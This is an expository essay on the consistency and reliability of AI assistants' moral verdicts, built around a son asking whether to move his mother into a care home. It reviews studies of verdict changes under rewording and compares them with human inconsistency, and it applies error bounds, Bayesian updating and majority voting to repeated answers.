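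Changes of wording are harder to judge. A reader could fairly take "put her in a home" as a weak sign that the mother is being forced, but a drop from 0.6 to 0.25 is a large change to base on one verb. It would be better for the system to state that it is assuming the mother objects, or to ask whether she does.

The user's opinion, too, is relevant in some cases and not in others. From "I feel sure this is right", the assistant learns that the son is confident but hardly anything about his mother. "My whole family thinks I'm wrong" might deserve some weight, because his relatives may know things he has not mentioned. A verdict that follows whichever opinion the user states is faulty, because the same assistant would then support the son and his sister in opposite conclusions.

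### Nearly 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit

The largest test of these causes is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, a March 2026 paper by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then wrote eleven altered versions of each post:

- three with surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one;
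- two with a changed point of view, one a first-person account without the forum's slang and the other a third-person account;
- six with persuasion cues, such as "most people I talked to say I overreacted".

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged every version at a temperature of 0.4. They chose from five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information. This produced about 129,000 judgements of altered posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each one with that model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post. On a smaller sample, they also changed the instructions by asking for the explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions to the system message (a separate field that deployers use), or sending the post without instructions.

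The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. The first column of figures shows how often three runs of the original post did not all produce the same verdict.

| Model | Repeats | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
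| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| All | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 |

The makers of all four models have since released newer ones, so these rates may not describe the assistants that people use now.

#### Surface edits

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits are mostly noise because the 7.5% figure for edits falls within the 4% to 13% range for repeats, but the two figures measure different things. Any of three repeated runs can be the odd one out, whereas an altered post has only one chance to differ from the usual verdict.

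The mismatch can be calculated when only two verdicts compete. If the system gives one of them with probability p on each run, three runs fail to agree with probability 3p(1 − p). A fourth run of the same text differs from the majority of those three with probability p(1 − p)[1 + 4p(1 − p)], which is always between one third and two thirds of the first figure. Chance alone would therefore change about 3% to 6% of verdicts, not 8.3%, and surface edits seem to add 2 to 5 percentage points.

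Some of those extra changes may be reasonable. One "surface" edit deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, where those details could well matter. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that every one kept the central conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

#### Point of view

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Models moved away from blaming one person and towards blaming everyone or no one. Their explanations also became more assertive, most of all for third-person accounts. A user who tells his story as someone else's may therefore get a different verdict in a more confident tone.

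The 24.3% reflects more than a change in point of view. The original posts were already in the first person, yet the first-person rewrites still changed 21.3% of verdicts. Those rewrites removed the forum's slang, and the models also received new instructions that replaced the forum's cruder labels with ones such as "at fault". Third-person accounts changed 27.3% of verdicts. The switch from "I" to "the main person" may therefore account for only about 6 points, and the slang and labels for most of the rest. The son's third-person test will show the effect of point of view more clearly if he keeps everything else in the question the same.

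#### Persuasion, and why self-defence backfired

The share of verdicts against the narrator rose both when he criticized himself and when he defended himself. It rose by 4.3 percentage points when he mentioned that other people blamed him, and by 1.9 points when he insisted that he had done nothing wrong. The first increase roughly fits the idea that assistants side with the user's opinion of himself, but the second goes against it.

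In one post, a man whose girlfriend gets anxiety after caffeine questions her decision to have a cup of Earl Grey. Three of the four models found no one at fault in the original post. The altered version replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic".

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. There is also a simpler explanation for some of the changes. For the self-justifying versions, the rewriting model had instructions to remove statements that conflicted with the narrator's self-justification, and in one example it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". A judge could reasonably be harsher on a narrator who no longer shows remorse. Either way, the son can't count on getting a more lenient verdict by announcing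 that he is right, and he should test whether his wording makes the verdict harsher or more lenient.

#### Answer format

Each of the two changes to structured instructions altered more than a fifth of the verdicts, though neither added anything to the story. Removing the instructions altered 55% of the verdicts.

This last figure is the least certain. Without labels to choose from, the models wrote ordinary advice, and another model had to match each reply to one of the five verdicts. That second model agreed with two human raters on only 47.5% and 55.9% of a test set, while the raters agreed with each other on 67.8%. It was much more reliable in judging whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, and the change on that question is still large. Verdicts that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the replies gave no verdict. People who ask for advice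 in an ordinary chat may therefore hear much less criticism than the same model would give when told to judge.

The format results come from 100 original posts, chosen to represent four verdicts equally. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the least likely to change. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of cases whose verdicts change easily, which weakens the paper's claim that format matters more than anything else.

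### Which questions are most fragile

Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone changed most often. Altering the posts changed "no one at fault" 54.0% of the time and "everyone at fault" 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for "the narrator is at fault" and 8.9% for "the other party is at fault". The order is more reliable than the numbers, because the paper elsewhere gives 30.2% for "no one at fault", and the four rates look too high to fit its overall rate of 12.4% for altered posts. The son's question probably gets one of the less stable verdicts, since an answer that permits the move would be unlikely to blame his mother for wanting to stay.

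Disagreement between runs also partly predicts whether a verdict will change when the post is altered. For 200 posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the original fifteen times. They used fourteen runs to calculate normalised entropy, a measure of how much the verdicts varied, and compared the remaining run with altered versions of the post to count how often the verdict changed. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract reports 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower range is more reliable because it comes from the analysis that uses separate runs for each measure.

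An altered post had a predicted 15% to 25% chance of getting a different verdict at an entropy of 0.05, and a 35% to 55% chance at 0.4. The son's 6 to 4 split has an entropy of about 0.42 on this five-verdict scale, so his case is at the fragile end. However, much of the predicted rise may be the same run-to-run variation measured again, because each comparison was between single runs.

Reasoning before answering did little to make verdicts more consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) with the three structured formats and found an overall flip rate of 19.4%. The fairest comparisons use the same underlying model with and without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three formats for 69.2% of texts with reasoning and 67.8% without, and DeepSeek did so for 61.3% and 58.6%.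 OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to reasoning.

Where the models' written reasoning showed them rechecking their conclusions in all three formats, the verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where they never rechecked. Different models tended to recheck on the same dilemmas, which suggests that hard cases led to both the rechecking and the disagreement, so rechecking itself may not have made the models inconsistent.

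### Contradictions within one ethical theory

A model's verdict might also vary because it applies a different moral theory each time. One answer about the care home might be based on outcomes and another on a rule against breaking promises. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum tried to remove this source of variation. They wrote four scenarios, including one about whether to lie to a mother with late-stage dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three in the language of duties and rules (deontology), three in that of outcomes (utilitarianism) and three in that of character (virtue ethics). Three small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered all 36 prompts. The researchers then translated the answers into formal logic, with help from another model, and looked for contradictions between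 answers within the same theory.

The headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from seven contradictory pairs of answers out of nine, all about lying to the mother and phrased in terms of duty. Across all scenarios, theories and models, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) were contradictory. Only one of those 19 was about fairness in funding libraries.

Even the lower figure probably exaggerates how often a user would notice a contradiction. In one prompt, lying to the mother violated a duty to tell the truth. In another, telling her the truth neglected a duty to protect her. Both ended with the question of whether "this" was morally correct, so they were about opposite acts and stressed different duties. In the worked example, a reader would see two similar answers from Llama. Both were hedged, and both described a comforting lie as possibly compassionate. The supposed contradiction was that the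 verdict depended on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against harm in the other.

The study also collected only one answer per prompt, so its results can't separate the effect of the prompt from chance. But it suggests a better version of the test for the son. He could ask ten times, in exactly the same words, for a verdict "considering only what will happen to her", then do the same for "considering only what I have promised her". If each prompt gets a steady verdict and the two verdicts differ, the original split probably came from how the assistant weighed the two kinds of reason.

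### How steady people are

People also change their moral verdicts, even within about a week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale, then rated it again six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. Another 11% moved to or from "neither". The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Since 54% of participants reversed themselves on at least one dilemma, the reversals did not come from just a few careless people.

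New reasons don't seem to explain most of these changes. A person who has found a good reason would usually stick to the new view, but when 241 of the participants returned for a third session, those who had changed a judgement before were more likely to change it again. Participants who reported changing their minds through thought or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Some of the rest may be measurement error, because people may take hypothetical cases online less seriously than real ones. But *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found similar stability beyond these dilemmas, in answers to two general questionnaires about morality.

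People are also less consistent when moral choices are hard. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Participants changed from their usual answer about 6% of the time in the easiest cases and up to 20% in harder ones, where the patients' advantages were more evenly matched. People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, much like the models that rechecked their reasoning.

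Wording affects people's moral judgements too. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) gave the same people differently framed versions of moral questions and concluded that the results are evidence against the reliability of some of these judgements.

By these figures, the four models that judged the Reddit posts were not obviously less consistent than people. A model's three runs did not all agree on 4% to 13% of posts, which implies that any two runs disagreed on roughly 3% to 9%. But the people answered different questions and had a week between answers, and the models' low temperature of 0.4 favoured consistency. The son's split is wider than any of these averages, though a person who found the decision hard might waver as much.

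People's verdicts can also change for reasons that don't apply to a fresh run of an AI system. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer and fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered most to them, and that a record of choices cannot show which. If the son's sister changes her mind about the care home, he can ask her why, but asking the assistant why its verdict changed in a new conversation won't help, because it has no record of the earlier answer.

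## How far one verdict should move your opinion

Most users ask once and have to decide how much to believe a single verdict, such as "permissible". Nobody can look up whether the verdict is right, but anyone who repeats the question can work out the minimum rate at which a single run is wrong.

### The least error a split allows

Suppose the assistant's underlying share of "permissible" verdicts on the son's question is 0.6, and exactly one of the two verdicts is right. If the move is permissible, the 40% of runs that answer "wrong" are mistaken. If the move is wrong, the 60% that answer "permissible" are mistaken. Either way, a single run has at least a 40% chance of being mistaken. For two verdicts with shares p and 1 − p, the lower bound on error is

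min(p, 1 − p)

The lower bound on the error rate is 50% for an even split and zero when every run agrees. The true error rate can be much higher, because a source that always gives the same verdict on a question is wrong in either all of its runs or none.

The calculation assumes that every run answers the same question on the same facts. The son can't pool his original runs with those that included the doctor's opinion, because the move might be permissible on one set of facts and wrong on the other. The calculation also uses the underlying share of "permissible" verdicts, which he doesn't know. His ten runs are compatible with a share from 26% to 88%, so they support a lower bound of at most about 12%. Sixty "permissible" verdicts out of 100 would support a bound of about 30%.

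The bound also requires the question to have a single right answer. There is still one when both options are acceptable, namely "permissible". If it is indeterminate whether the move is wrong, the bound no longer holds, and one could count every run as mistaken or count none as mistaken.

Legal scholars face the same problem with judges, who often disagree in cases where no one can look up the right answer. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, uses the disagreement to set an upper limit on how accurate the judges can be. He does not count a decision as an error if the law does not require a particular result.

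In one of his examples, seven judges hear similar cases and rule for the plaintiff 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of the time. If every case has one right result, some fixed fraction of plaintiffs should win, and each judge's error rate must be at least the gap between that fraction and the judge's own rate. The average gap is smallest if the right fraction is 30%, the middle judge's rate, so the judges must be wrong at least 12.9% of the time on average.

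In a conference draft of the article, Fischman applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. One judge granted 2% of claims and another 89%. If every claim had one right result, the judges decided at least 20% of them wrongly. If a fifth of the claims had no single right result, the judges still decided at least 10% wrongly. Fischman mentions an unresolved problem with the draft's confidence intervals, so these figures are approximate.

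Fischman could not observe two judges deciding the same claim. Two judges who each rule for plaintiffs half the time might agree on every case or on none, with the same overall rates. A deployer has better data, because it can put the same question to an assistant many times. Suppose it tests ten questions, and the less common verdict appears in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of runs on four of them and never on the other six. If every question has one right answer, at least 10% of all runs are mistaken. If the question with the widest split has no right answer, that minimum falls to 6%. It reaches zero only if none of the four split questions has a right answer.

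Computer scientists use similar reasoning to test AI systems whose answers no one can verify. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for a relation that must hold between the right answers to several questions, even if nobody knows them. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, though the check can't show which. Repeating a question is the simplest such check, since the right answer should be the same each time.

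Fluri and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust a model for high-stakes decisions if randomness alone often makes it contradict itself. This seems right for the son's question. It would be too hasty to judge the whole assistant this way, because a 6 to 4 split on one question doesn't establish a minimum error for any other.

### From one verdict to a credence

To decide how far a verdict should change his mind, the son needs to know how the assistant answers across many questions. Suppose it answers "wrong" in 80% of cases where the act is wrong and in 40% of cases where it is not. A "wrong" verdict is then twice as likely when the act is wrong as when it is not, and this ratio (0.8/0.4 = 2) is called the likelihood ratio.

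Bayes' rule tells him how to use it. He turns his credence c into odds, c/(1 − c), and multiplies:

odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio

If he starts with a credence of 0.50 that the move is wrong, his odds are 1. One "wrong" verdict raises them to 2, which is a credence of about 0.67. The assistant says "permissible" in 20% of cases where the act is wrong and 60% of cases where it is not, so a "permissible" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and lowers his credence to 0.25.

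| Credence before | After one "wrong" | After one "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

If the son and his sister both start at 0.50 and each ask once, they could end up at 0.67 and 0.25, and both would have responded correctly to the verdicts they received.

A source that correctly calls most wrong acts "wrong" is still uninformative if it says the same about permissible acts nearly as often. An assistant that answers "wrong" for 95% of wrong acts and 90% of permissible ones has a ratio of only 1.06, so its "wrong" verdict would move the son's opinion from 0.50 to 0.51. Someone who tested it only on clear wrongs such as theft and cruelty would miss this problem, because nearly all its answers would be correct.

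The 80% and 40% are invented, and for contested questions nobody can measure the real figures. Users have to guess them, so they should try a few values before relying on the result. If their conclusion is the same at a ratio of 1.2 as at 2, the exact guess hardly matters.

### A second run from the same source

If one "wrong" verdict doubles the son's odds, two would quadruple them if they came from two advisers whose mistakes were unrelated. Two runs from one assistant usually count for less. *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, shows why with a simple model of a partly reliable witness.

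In their model, a witness is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random, whatever the truth is. The listener doesn't know which. Let r be the probability that the witness is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable one says "wrong". Then

- the chance of a "wrong" report when the act is wrong is r + (1 − r)a
- the chance of a "wrong" report when it is not is (1 − r)a

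With r = 0.4 and a = 2/3, these come to 0.8 and 0.4, the same as before. So the son can treat his assistant as a source with a 40% chance of being reliable on his question and a 60% chance of guessing.

If two independent advisers of this kind both say "wrong", he should multiply his odds that the act is wrong by 4. If the same adviser says "wrong" twice, he has to allow that it may have guessed both times. The chance of two "wrong" reports is 0.4 + 0.6 × (2/3)² = 0.67 if the act is wrong and 0.6 × (2/3)² = 0.27 if it is not, so he should multiply his odds by only 2.5.

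An AI system may be even less informative than this, because whatever led it to a bad verdict in one run, such as a bias from training, is still there in the next. If an unreliable source makes one guess about a question and then repeats it, the son learns nothing from the second run. The table shows the results when he starts at 0.50.

| Verdicts | Credence that the move is wrong |
|---|---|
| One "wrong" | 0.67 |
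| "Wrong" from two independent advisers | 0.80 |
| "Wrong" twice from one source that guesses afresh each time | 0.71 |
| "Wrong" twice from one source that repeats its guess | 0.67 |
| One of each from two independent advisers | 0.40 |
| One of each from one source | 0.50 |

The last two rows differ because a reliable adviser in this model never contradicts itself. Once one adviser has given both verdicts, the son knows that it was guessing, and his credence returns to its starting value. Two advisers can disagree even when one of them is reliable, and the "permissible" verdict then counts for more because these advisers seldom give it when an act is wrong.

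Bovens and Hartmann showed that hearing a verdict twice from one source can sometimes be stronger evidence than hearing it once from each of two sources. If an unreliable source would hardly ever say "wrong", hearing it twice is good evidence that the source is reliable. When the chance that a source is reliable (r) is 0.4, the repeated verdict is stronger if the chance that an unreliable source says "wrong" (a) is below about 0.17. The result also assumes that an unreliable source guesses afresh each time, so it is a poor reason to keep asking the same assistant.

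The model is too strict about splits. A real assistant might lean towards the right verdict without always giving it, and then a split of six "permissible" to four "wrong" would carry a little information. But once the son knows the split, an eleventh run adds almost nothing, because it can only refine his estimate of how often the assistant gives each verdict.

An assistant from another company is not fully independent of the first either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports signs that GPT and Claude models choose the same wrong answers to difficult science questions more often than chance would explain. The user's sister, or a nurse who knows his mother, is likely to make different mistakes from the assistant's.

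### Accuracy on clear cases

People can score an assistant's moral verdicts only on questions where they already agree on the answer. Its measured accuracy therefore comes mostly from clear cases, but users tend to ask about cases they find hard.

Suppose an assistant gives the right verdict on 98% of clear questions and 60% of hard ones. On a test with nine clear questions for every hard one, it would score 94%. If it errs equally often in both directions, that score suggests a likelihood ratio of about 16, but the ratio on hard questions is only 1.5. On a hard question, a user who starts at a probability of 0.50 and relies on the overall score would move to 0.94 instead of 0.60.

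As Fischman notes, parties tend to settle the strongest and weakest claims, so the cases that reach a judge are unusually close. The questions people bring to an assistant are selected in a similar way, since someone who asks about a care home has probably already thought about it and been unable to decide.

The two tasks may also require different abilities. A model can learn that theft is wrong from the many sentences in its training text that state it. It has much less to copy when it must weigh a mother's safety against her wishes, and some writers in that text favor safety while others favor the person's wishes.

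Even a very strong system can be badly wrong in particular cases. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, by rotating or mirroring 200,000 positions in ways that could not affect the outcome. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search designed to find such failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. The comparison is generous to moral advice, because a chess engine can learn from who won its games and an AI giving moral advice has no comparable result to learn from.

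### The dispute over framing

Philosophers have argued for years about whether inconsistency of this kind undermines people's own moral judgements. A framing effect occurs when a morally irrelevant feature of the presentation, such as word choice or the order of two stories, changes someone's judgement. A moral intuition, in this debate, is a moral belief that a person has not inferred from other beliefs. Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, argues that framing effects undermine trust in such beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in five steps:

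1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where the intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that they are.
5. So moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without such support.

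The conclusion leaves open whether the intuitions are true. It says that a person needs some further reason to accept them.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but disputes the second and third. A framing effect can be real but too small to matter, so the argument works only if framing changes a large share of judgements. Sinnott-Armstrong says a belief is unjustified if its chance of error is as high as 0.45, but he doesn't show that framing makes error that likely.

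She then estimates the size of the effect from published experiments. In one, participants read about a man who lies to sell a defective car, to a stranger in one version and to a friend in the other. 88% rated lying to the friend as worse when they read the stranger version first, compared with 66% when they read the friend version first. She takes the 22-point difference as the chance that the order determined a participant's judgement. Across the experiments that found an effect, about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same if the order had changed, which she thinks is probably enough for some initial trust.

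#### Problems with the 80% figure

The figure measures consistency, but Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that people can be consistently wrong. He adds that evidence of framing alone could never show that intuitions are right less than half the time. This follows from the error bound. When two frames produce opposite verdicts on the same case, exactly one is mistaken, so a 20% chance of a change guarantees only a 10% chance of error if both frames are equally common. That is well below 0.45, but the actual chance of error could be higher.

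The 80% may also be too high. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021), McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that the difference between two groups doesn't measure the chance that a given person would change her mind, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Fischman's method for pairs of judges shows that with 88% of one group and 66% of the other giving the same verdict, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people might have judged differently under the other order.

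McDonald and colleagues also combined the results of 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, on the effect of describing the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost. In experiments that gave each description to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If opinions follow a bell curve, these effects would change the share of people answering yes to an evenly divided yes-or-no question by roughly 20 and 9 percentage points. McDonald and colleagues say their evidence makes intuitions look less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. Taken alone, the corrected figure seems to support her instead, although it too leaves out changes in opposite directions that cancel each other.

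Their better argument is that the acceptable error rate depends on the stakes. A rate that would be harmless in a trivial matter may be too high when a mistake could break up a family. In an earlier commentary, *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) likewise hold that framing would cause trouble even if it affected only a minority of judgements in small ways.

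#### The same arguments applied to an assistant

A researcher can give both frames to the same AI model in fresh conversations, and so doesn't have to infer the effect of framing from differences between groups. By Demaree-Cotton's measure, 92.5% of verdicts in the study of Reddit dilemmas stayed the same after surface edits and 75.7% stayed the same after a change in point of view, which is about as good as the human figures she accepts. The guaranteed error from framing would be about 4% and 12%, respectively.

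She left two questions open that the Reddit study helps to answer for models. One is whether several frames at once change more judgments than a single frame does. Each of two changes to the answer format altered about 23% of verdicts, but *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that 35.2% changed somewhere across the three formats. The effects accumulate, and one user's message differs from another's in many ways at once.

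Her other question is whether everyone is affected a little or a few people are affected a lot. For models, the equivalent question is whether verdicts on all posts are a little unstable or verdicts on a few posts are very unstable. Four models judged each post under three surface edits, which gave its verdicts twelve chances to change. If every judgement had the same 7.5% chance of changing, about 39% of posts would have kept all their verdicts. The actual figure was 59%, so the changes were concentrated in a minority of posts.

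An average flip rate is therefore a poor guide to a particular question. If the son's 6 to 4 split reflects the underlying share, the error rate is at least 40%. If he has no idea which verdict is right, his expected error rate is 50%, which is above the 45% that Sinnott-Armstrong regards as clearly too high, a threshold Demaree-Cotton does not dispute. The two philosophers disagree about sources that change their verdict a fifth of the time, but neither gives the son a reason to rely on a single run here.

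As part of her defence of intuitions, Demaree-Cotton argues that they may start out with some justification, which framing effects are too weak to remove. Some philosophers think that we also start out with some justification for believing what other people tell us. Her argument is hard to apply to an AI system's verdicts, which arguably have no such initial justification. A user needs some reason to think that the verdicts tend to be right before giving them any weight.

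Andow also worries about the strength of judgements. In one experiment on a six-point scale, the order of the cases moved the average answer about opening a trapdoor from 3.24 to 2.12. Both are below the midpoint of 3.5, so the typical judgement stayed on the same side but became much firmer. Similarly, a different wording might move an assistant from "probably permissible" to "clearly permissible". Counting verdicts would not reveal that change, and the son should not treat a confident tone as extra evidence.

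### Whether variation shows that the question is hard

So far the split has counted as evidence about the assistant, but it may also be evidence about the question. Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about how well someone has handled the evidence they already have. In a standard example, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel, then learns that thin air may have impaired her thinking. She has learned nothing new about the fuel, but she should become less sure of her calculation.

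The son's split would affect him in this way if it suggested that his question is easy to get wrong. The Reddit study provides some support for this. Different models tended to recheck their reasoning on the same dilemmas, and they agreed with each other on 24.6% of the posts that prompted a lot of rechecking, compared with 81.7% of those that prompted little.

Suppose half of all questions are clear and half are hard. On clear questions, the assistant gives its less common verdict 2% of the time. On half of the hard questions, its verdicts split 60–40, and on the rest it is as steady as on clear ones. If five runs produce both verdicts, the chance that the question is hard rises from 0.50 to 0.84. If all five agree, it falls only to 0.35. In this invented example, variation is good evidence that a question is hard, while agreement is weaker evidence that it's clear.

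A question may be hard because the reasons are closely balanced or, as seems likely in the son's case, because a deciding fact is missing. But some variation comes only from the system's faults. If an assistant's verdicts split 6 to 4 on whether the son may steal his mother's savings, he should conclude that something is wrong with the assistant.

If the son had been 90% confident that the move was permissible, the split could lower his confidence somewhat under either of two views. The philosopher David Christensen argues that higher-order evidence can require a person to set aside his original reasons, at least partly, when he decides how confident to be. Thomas Kelly replies that the original reasons still count, so someone who reasoned well may stay more confident than someone who reasoned badly. The split should matter more if the son relied on the same few facts that he gave the assistant,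 and less if he also relied on years of knowing his mother. In both cases it gives him a reason to be less sure, but doesn't favour "wrong".

### Rules for a user

A verdict can count as weak evidence when the assistant gives it in about five runs and under one or two rewordings of the question, and the user has some reason to think the assistant does better than chance on similar questions. A likelihood ratio of 2 is a reasonable upper guess, which would raise his confidence in the verdict from 0.50 to at most 0.67. He should apply that ratio once, however many runs agree. If a verdict moves him much further, he should be able to point to a fact or reason in the answer that he had missed.

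He should give the verdict no weight, and keep the credence he had before, if

- both verdicts come up often on the same text
- the verdict changes with wording that makes no moral difference
- the verdict follows whichever opinion he says he holds
- the answer relies on a fact that is false or that he hasn't checked

The son's original question fails on the first and last of these. He should stay at 0.50 and call the doctor. If the doctor says that his mother can't safely live alone, he should first decide how much that news changes his own view. The assistant's near-unanimous verdict of "permissible" after the same news can then move his view a little more, but he mustn't count the doctor's opinion twice.

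An assistant that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong, so steady verdicts need their own test. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. If a third judge who is always right joins them, the court becomes less consistent but more accurate. An assistant's verdicts can also be steady for bad reasons, such as an instruction from the deployer or a bias that affects every run. Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed on a science answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

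A user can catch some of this by changing a fact that ought to matter. The son might say in one version that his mother has agreed to move, and in another that she understands the risks and has refused. If the assistant answers "permissible" just as often in both, it is probably not responding to her wishes, and its consistency should not reassure him.

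## Combining repeated answers

The son has six answers of "permissible" and four of "wrong", and the obvious way to combine them is a majority vote. Developers use this method, called self-consistency, to get better answers to maths and science questions. On a moral question, a vote makes the answer less likely to change if he asks again, but whether it also makes the answer more accurate depends on something he can't observe.

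### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number K of voters choose between two answers, one of which is right, and each voter independently has the same probability p of choosing it. The probability that the majority is right is

P(K) = Σ C(K, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k from (K + 1)/2 to K, and C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of K. If p is above 0.5, this probability rises towards 1 as more people vote. Voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and 98% in a group of 101. If p is below 0.5, the probability falls towards 0 instead.

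*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions. Each voter must pick one of exactly two options. The voters must be equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and uninfluenced by each other or by anything outside.

Ten fresh runs of the son's question meet most of these conditions, since the underlying share of "permissible" verdicts is the same for every run and each answer is produced without access to the others. The doubtful condition is that each run is more likely than not to be right. If the share is 0.6, this condition holds only if the move is in fact permissible, so the son would need to know the answer already to tell whether the theorem applies.

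Adding more runs therefore makes a majority vote more likely to return the model's most common verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. If the model answers "permissible" in 60% of runs, a majority of eleven runs comes out as "permissible" 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 runs does so 98% of the time. If the son and his sister each took a majority of eleven, their chance of getting opposite verdicts would fall from 48% to 37%. With 101 runs each, it would fall to about 4%. They would agree more often, but they might well agree on a wrong verdict. A single run is wrong at least 40% of the time, whereas a vote of 101 runs is wrong either 2% or 98% of the time, depending on which verdict is correct.

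How much the size of the majority adds depends on how accurate each answer is. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before the vote is known, the majority has a 0.938 chance of being right. An 8 to 6 vote lowers that to 0.845. Only the margin matters in this calculation, so the son's 6 to 4 split would also give 0.845. But he has no evidence that each answer is 70% likely to be right. A source that answered "permissible" six times in ten whatever the truth would produce the same split, and he could learn nothing from it about whether the act is permissible.

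Sasahara and colleagues also show that good advisers often split. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers are on each side 61% of the time. A deployer could run such a vote and show users only the result. This would spare users some harmless disagreement, but it would also hide splits like the son's, which he has good reason to want to see.

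### A mixture of easier and harder questions

A deployer wants accuracy over many questions, where the theorem fails for another reason. A question that is hard for the model is hard on every run, so the runs tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose each run has a 0.9 chance of being right on half the questions and a 0.4 chance on the other half.

| Runs per question | Accuracy, easier half | Accuracy, harder half | Overall |
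|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.654 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.247 | 0.623 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

If every question had a 0.65 chance instead, accuracy would rise to 0.718 with three runs and 0.765 with five, and approach 1 as more runs are added. A single run has the same average accuracy in both cases, so you can't tell from that average whether voting will help.

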